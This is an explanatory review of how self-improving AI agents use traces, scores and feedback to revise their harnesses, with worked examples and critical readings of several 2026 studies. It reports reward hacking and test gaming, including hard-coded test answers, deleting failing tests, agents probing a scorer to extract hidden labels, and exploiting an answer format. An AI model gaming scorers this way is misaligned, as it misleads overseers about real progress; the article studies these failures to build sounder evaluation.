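# Logging and feedback design for self-improving AI agents

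## How a self-improving agent turns its records into changes

A self-improving agent is an AI system that uses records of its past work to change how it works next time. The agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. For example, it might open a file, run a command and read the result before choosing its next step. The harness is everything outside the model that shapes its behaviour, including prompts, stored notes, tools, memory and control code. Improvement can mean rewriting the notes, editing the harness code, or retraining the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output).

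Many agents keep logs but learn nothing from them. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as contributing to self-improvement only if it leads to an update that later work uses. Most of the design difficulty is in turning logs into such updates.

### One pass around the loop

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a suite of six games. The agent at time t is a pair, Aₜ = (B, Hₜ), where B is a fixed language model and Hₜ is the current harness. The existing version, Aₜ₋₁, plays one game, and the benchmark stores a score and the trace, the full ordered record of the run. An improvement method reads both and may propose edited harnesses. The benchmark runs each candidate on the same game instance, and a selection rule picks the winner, which can be the old harness. The model with the winning harness becomes Aₜ and plays the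 next game.

Real systems differ mostly in which component does each part. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) assigns execution, evaluation, optimisation and gating (deciding whether to keep a change) to separate modules, so the agent that does the task doesn't also grade it.

A log of proposed changes alone can overstate how much an agent has changed. *Organon* (2026), a study of agents that search for scientific and programming solutions, counts a proposed revision only if the agent went on to define, activate and use it. On one programming-contest problem, for example, the agent noticed that a new branch of its search code was unreachable and replaced it before activation.

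Deciding whether to keep or drop a change is probably harder than it looks. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rescored an unchanged coding agent on 40 held-out tasks (tasks that play no part in improving the agent). Its success rate still moved by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 percentage points, depending on the random seed, which is a difference of two to five tasks by chance. The gains from real updates exceeded this noise in seven of nine combinations on one model, but no method exceeded it on every seed of all three models.

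Choosing the best of several candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose ten new versions are exactly as good as the old one, and each solves any given task with probability one half. On 40 tasks, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points, and the best of ten such scores is on average about 12 points above the true rate of 50%. The loop would report a large gain even though no version had improved. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this effect the overfitting tax: the more runs a search ranks, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because its score is inflated.

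*Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a self-improving legal agent whose raw candidates' scores swung by several points from one step to the next. A gate kept only audited improvements on the best score so far, and that best score rose steadily from 45.3% to 55.8%. Some of the rise may be luck, because a best-so-far score cannot fall. A second agent on an unrelated model ended within 0.4 points of the first, which is some evidence of a real gain, though it went through the same gate on the same ten tasks.

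AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends that teams test every change to a deployed agent offline and roll it out gradually, because an agent that modifies itself at runtime in response to noisy feedback can get worse across the whole production fleet at once.

### Notes, code and weights need different records

Notes are the easiest thing for an agent to change. *RSI-Prime* (2026) gives the example of Reflexion, a system that turns feedback on a failed attempt into a written reflection for the next one. An agent can also change its harness code. A system called Self-Harness proposes edits to its own harness based on execution failures, then validates them. In both cases a language model reads the record, so the record has to be readable and specific. "Test failed" is close to useless on its own, so the record needs to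 include the command, the error message and the line of code that caused the error.

An agent can draw the wrong lesson even from detailed, readable records. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) warns that notes become misleading when the underlying model isn't competent enough to interpret its feedback. A wrong note can then stay in memory and affect later runs.

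Training the weights requires numbers, chiefly a reward, which is a score used to change the agent, either by training it or by selecting among versions of it. Simple methods need little else. In STaR and ReST-EM, which *ENGRAM* (2026) describes, a model generates solutions and trains on those that pass a filter, so the text of each solution and a verdict on it are enough. Many reinforcement-learning methods, which make rewarded outputs more likely, also need the probability that the model gave each token (a word or word fragment) when it produced it.

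Some systems use the same experience twice. In *OPD-Evolver* (2026), a fast loop writes memories from traces and rewards, and a slow loop trains the resulting behaviour into the model.

At least among methods that leave the weights alone, most changes are to text. Xu and colleagues split the final edits from three improvement methods into 915 pieces and found that 87.9% changed prompts or memory and 12.1% changed the execution harness. None changed the improvement procedure itself, although one method was allowed to edit its whole repository.

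It is unclear how much the old records contribute. *SelfSearch* (2026) cut a self-improving coding agent off from the records of its earlier improvement episodes. The agent's mean success on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, fell modestly, by 2.1 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another. But the agent kept all the code it had already rewritten, which still contained part of what it had learned from the records.

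### What a record looks like

The feedback format in *SelfImprove-Bench* consists of an identifier, a task description, an ordered list of step records and an overall evaluation. A step is one model output and any response to it, such as a tool result. Each step record has fields for the prompt, the action, the environment's response, a success flag, a score and written feedback, and it can also hold images and details of the model call. The benchmark uses games, but the format also applies to other work.

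In a hypothetical example, a billing program crashes when a customer has no orders, because it divides by the number of orders to get an average. The task is to fix the crash without breaking anything else, and the agent takes three steps.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Bug report and file list | Bug report plus the contents of `invoice.py` | Bug report, file contents and the edit |
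| Action | Open `invoice.py` | Return `None` when there are no orders | Run the one test about empty orders |
| Environment response | The code, with a comment that the monthly report prints this value as currency | File saved | 1 test passed |
| Success | true | true | true |
| Score | null | null | null |
| Feedback | null | null | null |

The overall evaluation then holds:

- Status: completed
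- Task success: false
- Task score: 0
- Feedback: 11 of 12 hidden tests pass; the monthly report fails because it cannot print `None` as currency
- Metrics: 3 actions

All three steps happen within one turn, meaning everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

A task can fail even when every step succeeds, because the step flags only record whether each tool call worked. AWS recommends collecting feedback on each step, on the task, and on the whole session, where feedback should show whether the user got what they came for. Session feedback usually comes from users, either directly or through signs such as follow-up questions.

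The mistake is easy to find in the full record. At step 2, the agent could see the comment about currency but returned `None` anyway, and at step 3 it ran one test when it could have run them all. A useful note would be to check how other code uses a value before changing its type, and a useful harness change would be to run the full test suite before the agent can finish.

With only the final score of 0, there is no way to tell whether the agent edited the wrong file, ran out of time, or never started because the test machine was down. Jiang and colleagues call this credit assignment failure, meaning that a final verdict doesn't show which step caused the error. They rerun the agent with the correct answer supplied, then compare the failed run with this reference run to find where the two diverge. In the simplest setup, training on the 0 alone would discourage all three steps of the failed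 run equally, including the sensible decision to open the right file.

A score of 1 recorded without other details doesn't show how the agent earned it, either. If the agent could edit every test, it would get the same score for deleting the failing test as for fixing the bug.

Akhbari's definition of the record adds to this format. Each step also includes the state that agents share, the acting agent's private memory and the operations available to each agent, because a system that rewrites itself can change these during a run. Each step should also include the model and harness version for the same reason.

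### OpenAI's example: comments become tests

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* is a runnable code notebook that turns raw traces into proposed harness changes. Its agent is a financial analyst that uses 24 files to answer questions about a fictional company. Some of the files conflict by design. For example, the board presentation gives annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, while the finance department's table gives $36.9 million.

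The notebook runs the agent on five questions and exports a trace of each run. A simulated human reviewer comments on every answer, listing what it must contain and what it must not claim. For example, the reviewer requires the answer on customer concentration to combine two customers that belong to the same parent company, because counting them separately understates the risk. A language model adds its observations. Another model call turns the traces and comments into five repeatable tests. These can combine literal text checks with a written rubric that a judge model applies.

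HALO, a trace-analysis package, takes in the harness settings, traces, comments, tests and test results, and ranks changes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to implement. Its top recommendation was a fixed ledger of key facts, with rules about which source to trust for each. Its second was stricter checks on the files the agent writes, and its third was to add the five tests permanently to the project's test suite.

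OpenAI's demonstration is clear and useful for showing how the parts connect, but it provides very little evidence of improvement. All five tests passed on the answers the agent had already given, and the model that wrote the tests had seen those answers. By default, GPT-5.5 acts as analyst, commentator, test writer and judge. OpenAI never reruns the agent with the revised harness, so there is no before-and-after comparison.

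One of the comments also contains a mistake, which the test generated from it repeats. According to the simulated reviewer, the agent should mention "rising burn", meaning that the company is spending its cash faster each month. The files give only one burn figure, $2.9 million a month, so they don't show whether burn is rising. The test still describes the burn as "material/rising". A later version of the agent could satisfy that wording by asserting something the evidence doesn't support. This seems like a good example of why OpenAI advises experts and developers to check generated tests before relying on them.

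One of the harness's own tools has a similar weakness. This script sorts the agent's claims into supported and unsupported by checking whether the cited files exist, without opening them. It would count a claim that the company has 30 months of cash left as supported if the claim cited the accounts, even though they show 11 months.

### When the score becomes the target

The existence of a cited file is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, which here is evidence that backs the claim. A scorer is anything that turns a trace or its result into a number or verdict, such as a test suite, a rule, a user's reaction or another model acting as judge. All scorers rely on proxies to some extent. Akhbari writes e for the score a system can compute and q for the true quality, which nobody can compute, and defines the proxy-quality gap as the distance between the two. The loop raises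 e, which its designers hope will also raise q.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training, but that the link breaks down as optimisation pushes the model into unfamiliar territory. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

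In an invented example, a coding agent receives 100 bug reports, each with one test. The goal is working fixes, but the loop keeps whichever version passes the most tests.

| Version | Bugs really fixed | Tests passed by hard-coding the expected answer | Proxy: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 30 | 85 |

The proxy and the goal both rise from A to B, so the tests look like a good measure. From B to C, the proxy rises by 25 and the goal falls by 5, but the loop still keeps C.

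Version C is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists hard-coded solutions among real examples from language models. It also includes an older example, in which an agent in a racing game spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race.

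Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal one, from 2022. Under their definition, a proxy is unhackable only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The tests in the example fail that standard at the move from B to C. Some writers use the term "reward hacking" only when the true reward falls. A broader definition also includes cases where the score rises but the true reward stays the same. These cases also matter to someone running an improvement loop, because the loop has used up its budget without making progress.

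*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the stricter kind in a legal reasoning model. After training, the model's answers to 84 held-out items had more of the surface features that the reward favoured but were less accurate. The model wrote more, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing itself to an answer. The effect appeared across the tasks, with one partial exception. The sample is small, but the setting is closer to professional work than a racing game is.

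*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* also describes a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, and true reward dropped sharply past a certain level of capability. If the same holds for self-improving agents, a scorer that was good enough for an agent's early versions may fail because the agent has improved.

### Diagnosing, rewarding and auditing

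People and programs use the same trace for diagnosis, reward and auditing. Diagnosis means finding what went wrong so that a person or model can propose a fix, and the more detail the trace has, the better. For reward, the trace is reduced to a score used to choose which behaviour to reinforce or which version to keep. Auditing means checking whether the gain is real and how the agent achieved it, so the agent must have had no chance to optimise against the check or alter it.

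Using one record for several of these purposes causes problems. For example, OpenAI's reviewer comments are first used for diagnosis. Once they become tests and the harness evolves to pass them, they function as a reward, and an auditor can no longer learn much from a passing result.

A score alone can also reveal the answers to a test. Akhbari describes the Automated Alignment Researcher, a group of nine AI agents looking for better training methods. The scores they received were meant to guide their research, but some agents submitted both possible labels for a hidden test example and compared the scores to find the right answer.

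AIRA₂, an automated machine-learning researcher in the same paper, handles this by splitting its data three ways. The agents train on one part, the search uses a second to choose which candidates survive, and the third stays hidden from both until the run is over.

Xu and colleagues also keep fresh game instances out of the improvement loop, and their results show that replay scores alone can be misleading. One method, AHE, raised its average from 0.768 to 1.009 on replays of farming games it had already practised on, but fell from 1.105 to 1.080 on new farming games of the same difficulty. In Minecraft, its replay score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, while its score on held-out games rose from 0.505 to 0.720.

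## Meta-Harness: full execution logs compared with scores and summaries

In the billing example, a score of 0 did not show the cause of the failure. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters to an improvement loop. It compared a coding agent that had the full records of every earlier attempt with agents that had only the code and scores, or the code, scores and summaries. The agent with full records did far better. Later work has found smaller effects, and the difference probably has several causes.

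### How the search works

Meta-Harness leaves the model alone and searches for better harness code. For a fixed model M, a harness H and a task x from a distribution of tasks X, running the agent produces a trace τ, and a reward function r(τ, x) scores it. The goal is the harness with the highest expected score:

H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)], where x ~ X and τ ~ p_M(H, x)

The expectation averages over tasks and the randomness in the model's output. It can't be computed exactly, so the search uses the average score on a fixed sample of tasks, called the search set. If cost matters as well as accuracy, Meta-Harness keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both (the Pareto frontier).

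The search has six steps:

1. The researchers supply a few starting harnesses, such as a plain prompt and existing hand-written designs. The system scores them and stores the results.
2. A coding agent, the proposer, looks through the stored files and tries to work out why earlier harnesses failed.
3. The proposer writes new harnesses, each a single Python file.
4. A quick test rejects code that doesn't run.
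5. A separate program runs each remaining candidate on the search set and saves its code, scores and traces in a new directory.
6. The loop goes back to step 2. After a fixed number of iterations, the researchers score the Pareto frontier on test data that the proposer never sees.

A typical run takes a few hours and evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. The proposer was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6.

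The proposer decides for itself which candidate to build on and which files to open. It searches with ordinary commands such as `grep`, which finds lines containing given text, and `cat`, which prints a file. It has to be selective because the records are far too long to fit in a prompt. In the largest setting, one evaluation produced up to 10 million tokens of records. Lee and colleagues estimate that six earlier methods for improving text or code produced 2,000 to 26,000 tokens.

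Meta-Harness logged which files the proposer read in the paper's most demanding setting, TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The proposer opened a median of 82 files per iteration, and never fewer than 69. About 41% of these files were harness code, 40% were traces, and only 6% were scores or summaries.

### What happened without the traces

The comparison used text classification. A model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives labelled examples one at a time, stores them in a memory, and then labels new cases. Across three datasets, it matches criminal charges to case descriptions, diseases to symptoms, and chemical ingredients to the molecules they produce. The harness controls what the model remembers and which past examples go into each prompt. For example, the most accurate harness on the final frontier lists all possible labels, shows one relevant example of each, and puts similar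 cases with different labels side by side.

| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Candidates that beat the model with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median column is more useful than the best-score column because the best of many candidates depends partly on luck. With raw traces, even the median candidate beat the best one from either of the other searches. Summaries written by a language model barely changed the median, and the best score was lower with them.

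In the first condition, which Lee and colleagues call "scores only", the proposer could still read the code of every earlier harness, so the comparison measures what traces add to code and scores. They also ran a control without search, in which the proposer wrote independent harnesses from the same starting point. The control's median was 34.0% and its best was 44.2%, about the same as the searches without traces. In this setting, old code and its scores seem to have helped the proposer hardly at all.

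The accuracies in the table are from the search set. Lee and colleagues don't say which data this comparison uses, but the full-trace figures are identical to those they describe elsewhere as search-set accuracy. The proposer had therefore read traces from the same examples that determined the scores, and more detailed records gave it more opportunity to fit a harness to those examples.

The selected harness scored 48.6% on the test set, about 8 points below the best search score. There are no test scores for the searches without traces, so it's unclear how much of the 15-point gap would remain on new data, though some of it probably would. The selected harness beat ACE, a hand-designed memory system, by 7.7 points on the test set. Most of that lead came from the criminal charge data, where the harness scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. On the chemistry data, the harness was two points worse.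 On nine datasets not used in the search, it scored 73.1% to ACE's 70.2%.

The comparison also covers only one domain and one proposer model, and Lee and colleagues give no range of results across repeated searches. Text classification had the smallest records of their three domains, so the experiment doesn't test whether a proposer benefits from 10 million tokens per evaluation. It tests only one kind of summary, and a longer or more structured one might have kept more useful detail.

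### Why a summary can lose the cause

A harness's decisions may have effects that appear many steps later. For example, Terminus-KIRA, the existing harness that the TerminalBench-2 search started from, makes the agent confirm that it has finished. When the agent declares a task complete, the harness shows it a checklist and sets a flag marking completion as pending. A second declaration ends the run. But if the agent runs a command to check its work before declaring completion again, the harness clears the flag, and the next declaration brings up the checklist again.

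An agent could therefore solve a task early and then spend 15 to 40 or more steps checking its solution. On one web server setup task, runs failed after the agent had effectively solved the problem and then repeated this loop for 30 to 60 steps.

The trace of such a run preserves the order of events: declaration, checklist, command, declaration, checklist. By reading it alongside the code, the proposer found that two lines resetting the flag caused the loop. Because no single step looks wrong, a summary might omit the sequence and report only that the agent ran out of steps while checking its work. That would suggest an over-cautious agent, and the obvious fix would be a prompt telling it to check less.

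The diagnosis was specific and plausible, but deleting the two lines lowered the overall score, so a better explanation of one failure doesn't guarantee a better harness.

The same search shows why it helps to keep records of several attempts. The first two candidates contained different bug fixes but shared a new prompt, which told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%, down from 64.4% for the starting harness. The proposer concluded that the clean-up instruction had made the agent delete things it still needed. Its third candidate restored the old prompt, kept the first candidate's bug fixes, and scored 63.3%.

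The proposer could have spotted the shared prompt from the code alone, but the deletions happened during the runs. A summary of the first run could easily have omitted them, because there was no second failure yet to compare it with.

This is only weak evidence that the proposer was right. Each of the four scores matches a whole number of successes out of 90, which suggests about 90 runs per candidate. If so, the third candidate succeeded on four more runs than the first, which could easily be chance.

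After six changes that lowered the score, the proposer left the control code alone. Its seventh candidate, the best so far, collected basic information about the machine, such as the installed programming languages and available files, and put it in the agent's first prompt. On the full benchmark, the final harness scored 76.4%, compared with a published 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. (The 64.4% above comes from the search log and isn't comparable with these figures.) The search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks, so 76.4% isn't a held-out score.

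Traces can also show that a higher score is misleading. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a harness change that raised scores on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, by exploiting the answer format. The pass and fail results looked like progress, and only the traces showed that the agent wasn't finding information any better. On a set of telecoms customer-service tasks, however, the same system had five rounds of earlier traces and still accumulated damage from several edits, each too small to trigger its check.

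A transcript of the model's inputs and outputs may still miss the cause of a failure. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never run a command that the model requested, or may return only part of the result. Its system therefore keeps a second trace, which records selected function calls inside the harness with their arguments, return values and errors. Designers should also record internal state such as the completion flag in Terminus-KIRA.

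### Smaller effects in other systems

*SelfSearch* instead tested records of agents editing copies of their own code. Each record contained the agent's reasoning, tool calls and changes from one editing session. The agents saw no benchmark tasks during the search. Two parallel lines of agents ran for ten generations, and each new generation could read the previous generation's records from both lines.

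Without these records, mean scores on SWE-bench Verified were 2.1 points lower with GPT models and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek models. Each mean combines two final agents on 120 tasks, so these losses amount to only five and seven successes out of 240 runs. The comparison also used only one search per condition, and chance could account for much of the losses.

The losses look larger relative to the search's gains. With the records, mean success rose from 75.0% to 76.2% for the GPT agents and from 81.7% to 86.7% for the DeepSeek agents. Without them, the GPT agents' mean success fell slightly, to 74.2%, and the DeepSeek agents gained about two percentage points instead of five.

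*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) also passes full traces to the improver. After each round, a language model receives the harness code, the performance metrics and every prompt, response, tool call and result. It then rewrites the harness or starts a round of weight training. On a task with 191 possible criminal charges, harness changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight training then raised it to 70.1%.

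These gains don't show how much the traces helped, because Hebbar and colleagues never ran the system without them. The later harness changes on this task largely built a conventional statistical text classifier and adjusted its settings. An improver could plausibly have made those adjustments from scores alone. The 70.1% also isn't a held-out score in the sense used here, because the training ran its generated programs against the test split.

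*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) provides a more direct comparison with Meta-Harness. It extends the method to search for accuracy, safety and low token use together. Replacing traces with scores reduced the average result across ten domains only from 61.1% to 60.4%, but the average for the three safety domains fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. If all ten domains count equally, the safety domains account for the whole drop, and average accuracy on the other seven hardly changed.

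| Study | Records removed | Result with records | Result without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Task traces | 50.0% (median, search set) | 34.6% | 15.4 |
| Mukherjee and Tanjim | Task traces | 61.1% (ten domains) | 60.4% | 0.7 |
| *SelfSearch*, GPT | Earlier editing records | 76.2% (SWE-bench Verified) | 74.2% | 2.1 |
| *SelfSearch*, DeepSeek | Earlier editing records | 86.7% (SWE-bench Verified) | 83.8% | 2.9 |

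(The GPT difference is 2.1 before rounding.) Lee and colleagues' result is the outlier. It is also well above the 4.0 points that *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) found in a pre-registered trial of lessons from failure traces.

### Why the effects might differ

The choice of test data probably explains part of the gap. The Meta-Harness figures come from examples the proposer had studied, whereas the *SelfSearch* agents had seen no benchmark tasks before their evaluation. The starting points also differed. The model scored 27.4% on the classification test set with no examples, which left a lot of room for a better harness, while the initial *SelfSearch* agents already solved at least three quarters of their tasks.

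The two systems also differ in what an agent can still use once records are removed. In Meta-Harness, a separate program runs the evaluations, so a proposer without traces knows little about how a harness behaves. A *SelfSearch* agent without old records can still run commands on its current code and see what happens, and it inherits the tools that earlier agents wrote.

*SelfSearch* gives only mixed support for the idea that records of real tasks are more valuable than records of editing sessions. Two comparison searches in the study did receive traces and test results from ten SWE-bench tasks. On the remaining 110 tasks, their selected agents scored 77.3% and 76.4% with GPT models, while the two *SelfSearch* agents scored 78.2% and 75.5%. With DeepSeek models, both *SelfSearch* agents did slightly better than either comparison. Ten tasks may be too few to learn much from, and the budgets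 weren't equal.

The small effect in *MoMHa* is harder to explain, because its search closely resembles Meta-Harness. One likely reason is that Mukherjee and Tanjim gave their proposer written guidance for each domain, including useful strategies and common failures from earlier Meta-Harness runs. They say this means the proposer doesn't have to rediscover these lessons from traces. If so, traces are most valuable when an improver starts on an unfamiliar task, and less valuable once someone has written down the lessons from earlier traces.

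My best guess is that raw traces usually help, but that 15 points is a poor estimate of how much they would help elsewhere.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the smaller problem. If all 60 candidates in a run produced 10 million tokens each, the logs would total 600 million tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 2.4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Reading is more expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models used in *SelfSearch*, costs $0.20 per million input tokens. Reading all 600 million tokens once would cost about $120, and having the proposer reread its whole history at every iteration would cost many times more. For comparison, the complete *SelfSearch* searches cost $6.52 and $4.03.

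Searchable storage avoids most of this overhead, because the proposer uses tokens only on the files it opens. Lee and colleagues recommend giving each candidate its own directory, with consistent file names and a machine-readable format such as JSON. They also suggest a small command-line tool that lists the best candidates and shows the differences between any two. Without one, the proposer can waste tokens navigating the directories.

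Search tools can also lose evidence. In *SelfSearch*, one DeepSeek agent wrote a tool that shortened long lines by keeping only the beginning and end, which hid any matching text in the middle. The next generation found the problem in the records and changed the tool to centre each excerpt on the match. For the GPT agents, several short excerpts could add up to an oversized response. They added an overall limit, then filters, and finally links between each tool result and the call that produced it.

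Some researchers prefer to process traces before the improver reads them. *HarnessPro* (2026) argues that the relevant evidence is often scattered across long runs, and uses a separate agent to compare several attempts at the same task. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) converts each trace into a uniform list of actions and their observed effects, which makes runs easier to compare. *TTHE* (2026) keeps the trace but truncates long fields.

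Having a model process the logs adds a risk of factual errors. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) guards against this by checking the model's account against automatic logs. The recorded score overrides the score the model reports. The system also deletes any mention of a stored skill that the agent never called, and restores calls that the model left out. These structured records are quite different from the summaries that Lee and colleagues tested, so the poor result with summaries doesn't rule out using structured records.

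A sensible compromise is to keep the raw records and use summaries as an index. In *SelfSearch*, agents start from a file that links short factual summaries to the full traces and code, so they can still open the original if a summary omits something important.

The raw files can also help answer questions that nobody thought of during the run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) keeps the exact code and prompts, the evaluator's output, the links between each candidate and its parents, and the details needed to rerun the evaluation. It excludes any trace that its researchers can't rerun. It includes each type of record because the researchers couldn't do at least one of their analyses with the score alone.

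## A pre-registered trial of what failure records add

Most of the comparisons in the previous section ran only one search per condition, so luck could explain much of each difference. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, by Arkid Mitra and Snehil Saluja, tests more carefully whether a large model writes better notes for a small agent when it can read the agent's failures. Mitra and Saluja registered their main comparisons, thresholds and decision rules before opening the data, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. An outside collaborator ran the experiments, while Mitra and Saluja kept the answer keys and did the scoring.

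The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Its weights stayed frozen while the notes in its prompt changed. Reading failure traces raised accuracy on short, isolated decisions by 4.0 percentage points. But a search without traces produced about 60% of the total improvement on those decisions, and the trial did not demonstrate that the learned notes helped on longer tasks.

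### Why the control group needs its own search

In an improvement loop, a writer reads an agent's failures and writes notes based on them, and the loop tries many notes on a development set and keeps the ones that score best. This selection can help even if the writer has never seen a failure, so comparing the agent before and after it receives the notes doesn't show how much the failure records contributed.

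Suppose the task description says that an agent should change a delivery address before it changes the items in an order. A writer with no access to the agent's history could propose ten wordings of that rule, and the small model might follow only two of them. A loop that keeps those two has improved the agent, and the improvement will hold up on new cases because the agent follows the rule more often. A held-out test would expose a note that was selected by chance, but it wouldn't show that the failure records had contributed nothing here.

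Mitra and Saluja therefore ran a second search with the same writer, prompts, loop, selection rule and budget limits. The writer received the same feedback from the development set, but a fixed sentence replaced the records of the agent's work. The two searches aren't perfectly matched, because they can explore different notes even under the same limits.

### A small gain on single decisions

The main test used the retail part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves customers under a written shop policy. Mitra and Saluja generated conversations that stop at one decision with a fixed correct answer, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first. The writer, a larger Qwen model, produced short lessons of the form "WHEN situation THEN action". It did 12 separate runs for each of three kinds of decision. The final test used 2,997 cases that nobody had opened until then.

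| Notes in the agent's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard harness) | 70.3% |
| From the search without traces | 76.8% |
| From the search with traces | 80.9% |

The traces added 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 5.7, so they very probably helped on these cases. Before the trial, Mitra and Saluja had set 5 points as the smallest gain worth having, which is above their estimate but within the interval. Compared with the search without traces, the lessons also reduced wrong changes to customers' records by 3.1 points (1.7 to 4.6).

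The total gain over the standard harness was 10.5 points. Without the matched search, all of it would have seemed to come from learning from failures, overstating the effect of the traces by a factor of 2.6.

Both writers had been told the target rules, which is an important limit on what the 4.0 points mean. The whole gain from the search without traces came from one of the three kinds of decision, where the writer's task description stated the rule. The experiment therefore measures whether reading failures helps a large model phrase a known rule so that a small model follows it. It doesn't measure whether a writer can discover a rule from failures, which is probably the more valuable use of a log. The trial didn't include a version in which neither writer knew the rules. In that version, the search without traces would probably have suffered more than the search with them, because it had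 no other source for the rules.

Better phrasing also works only for some rules. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, gave an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 explicit statements of a user's preferences. Stating that text messages should end with the user's first name cut violations from 100% to zero. But when the rule was to keep a running total of payments, the agent still broke it in 44% of cases. A rule like that probably needs code in the harness, no matter how many failures the person writing the instructions has read.

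### No demonstrated gain in full conversations

Mitra and Saluja then tested the trace-based notes on the official retail benchmark, where the agent handles the whole conversation. Over 114 tasks with four trials each, the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time with the standard harness and 81.6% with the notes, a difference of −1.3 points (interval −5.9 to +3.3). On the 40 tasks they had never used during development, the difference was −0.6 points (−6.9 to +6.3). Both intervals are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. This part of the trial did not include a search without traces, so it measures the effect of the notes as a whole and can't isolate what the traces contributed.

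The agent did follow the notes, and the number of conversations in which it changed the items before the address fell from six to zero. However, six out of 456 conversations is only 1.3%, so removing this error could raise the success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. The generated cases concentrated on a few kinds of decision, and at least this mistake was rare in ordinary conversations. Any development set built from known failures can have this problem, because it shows how well a lesson fixes an error but not how often the error happens.

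### The admission test for single lessons

A library of notes can contain good and bad lessons that cancel out, so Mitra and Saluja also tested lessons individually. Their gate switches each candidate on or off at random over many runs and estimates its effect against a changing background of other lessons. To pass, a lesson must meet four conditions:

- It has a credible gain of more than one point.
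- The runs include enough cases in every context, such as each type of decision.
- In each context, the probability that it costs more than one point is below 10%.
- It stays within a limit on harm, such as wrong changes to an order.

The third condition exists because a lesson can help on average but harm one type of request, as happened with the retail lessons. Of 12 candidates, tested on 20,400 decisions, the gate rejected four that pushed the agent to ask or confirm again, because each hurt in at least one context. Two lessons passed, "change the address first" with an estimated gain of 4.7 points and "list only the first change" with 2.7. Both estimates come from the data used to select the lessons, and Mitra and Saluja ran no held-out test of either. The search without traces had also written the address lesson almost word for word, so its success provides little evidence about the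 value of failure records.

Mitra and Saluja did run a held-out test for tool use, on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent calls functions in simulated services such as a file system or a trading account. The benchmark has 200 scenarios, each in a normal and a long version. They used 50 scenarios for writing lessons, 30 for the gate and 120 for the final test.

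None of the eight lessons written from traces passed the gate, and every estimate was within 2.5 points of zero. The only lesson that passed came from the search without traces. It told the agent to call `pwd`, the command that prints the current folder, whenever it didn't know which folder it was in. (The comparison between writers is less clean here, because this one had read the function documentation and the trace writer hadn't.)

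The `pwd` lesson raised the score by 4.9 points at the gate (90% credible interval 1.9 to 8.0). On the 240 held-out items, it lowered the score by 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to +3.1), and the gate's estimate lies outside that interval.

Overfitting is the most likely explanation, because the gate tested several lessons on only 60 items. Switching lessons on and off at random separates each lesson's effect from the others, but it doesn't protect against overfitting. A strict threshold doesn't either, because the estimates that clear it are often the most inflated. The lesson may still have a small real benefit, but only a test on new tasks could show it.

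### A note that taught nothing scored higher

On the same held-out items, Mitra and Saluja tried a neutral note. In it, they told the agent that it could call functions, that requests would arrive one at a time, and that it should handle each one and reply, but gave no advice on how to do so. With this note, the agent scored 4.5 points higher than with the standard harness (0.7 to 8.4), a larger gain than from the `pwd` lesson or from the eight trace lessons together.

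This comparison was descriptive and not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it may not hold up. But it suggests a problem with using an empty prompt as the baseline. The standard BFCL harness has no system note, and adding almost any note may change how a small model behaves. If a learned lesson beats an empty prompt by four points, the whole gain might come from having a note, regardless of its content.

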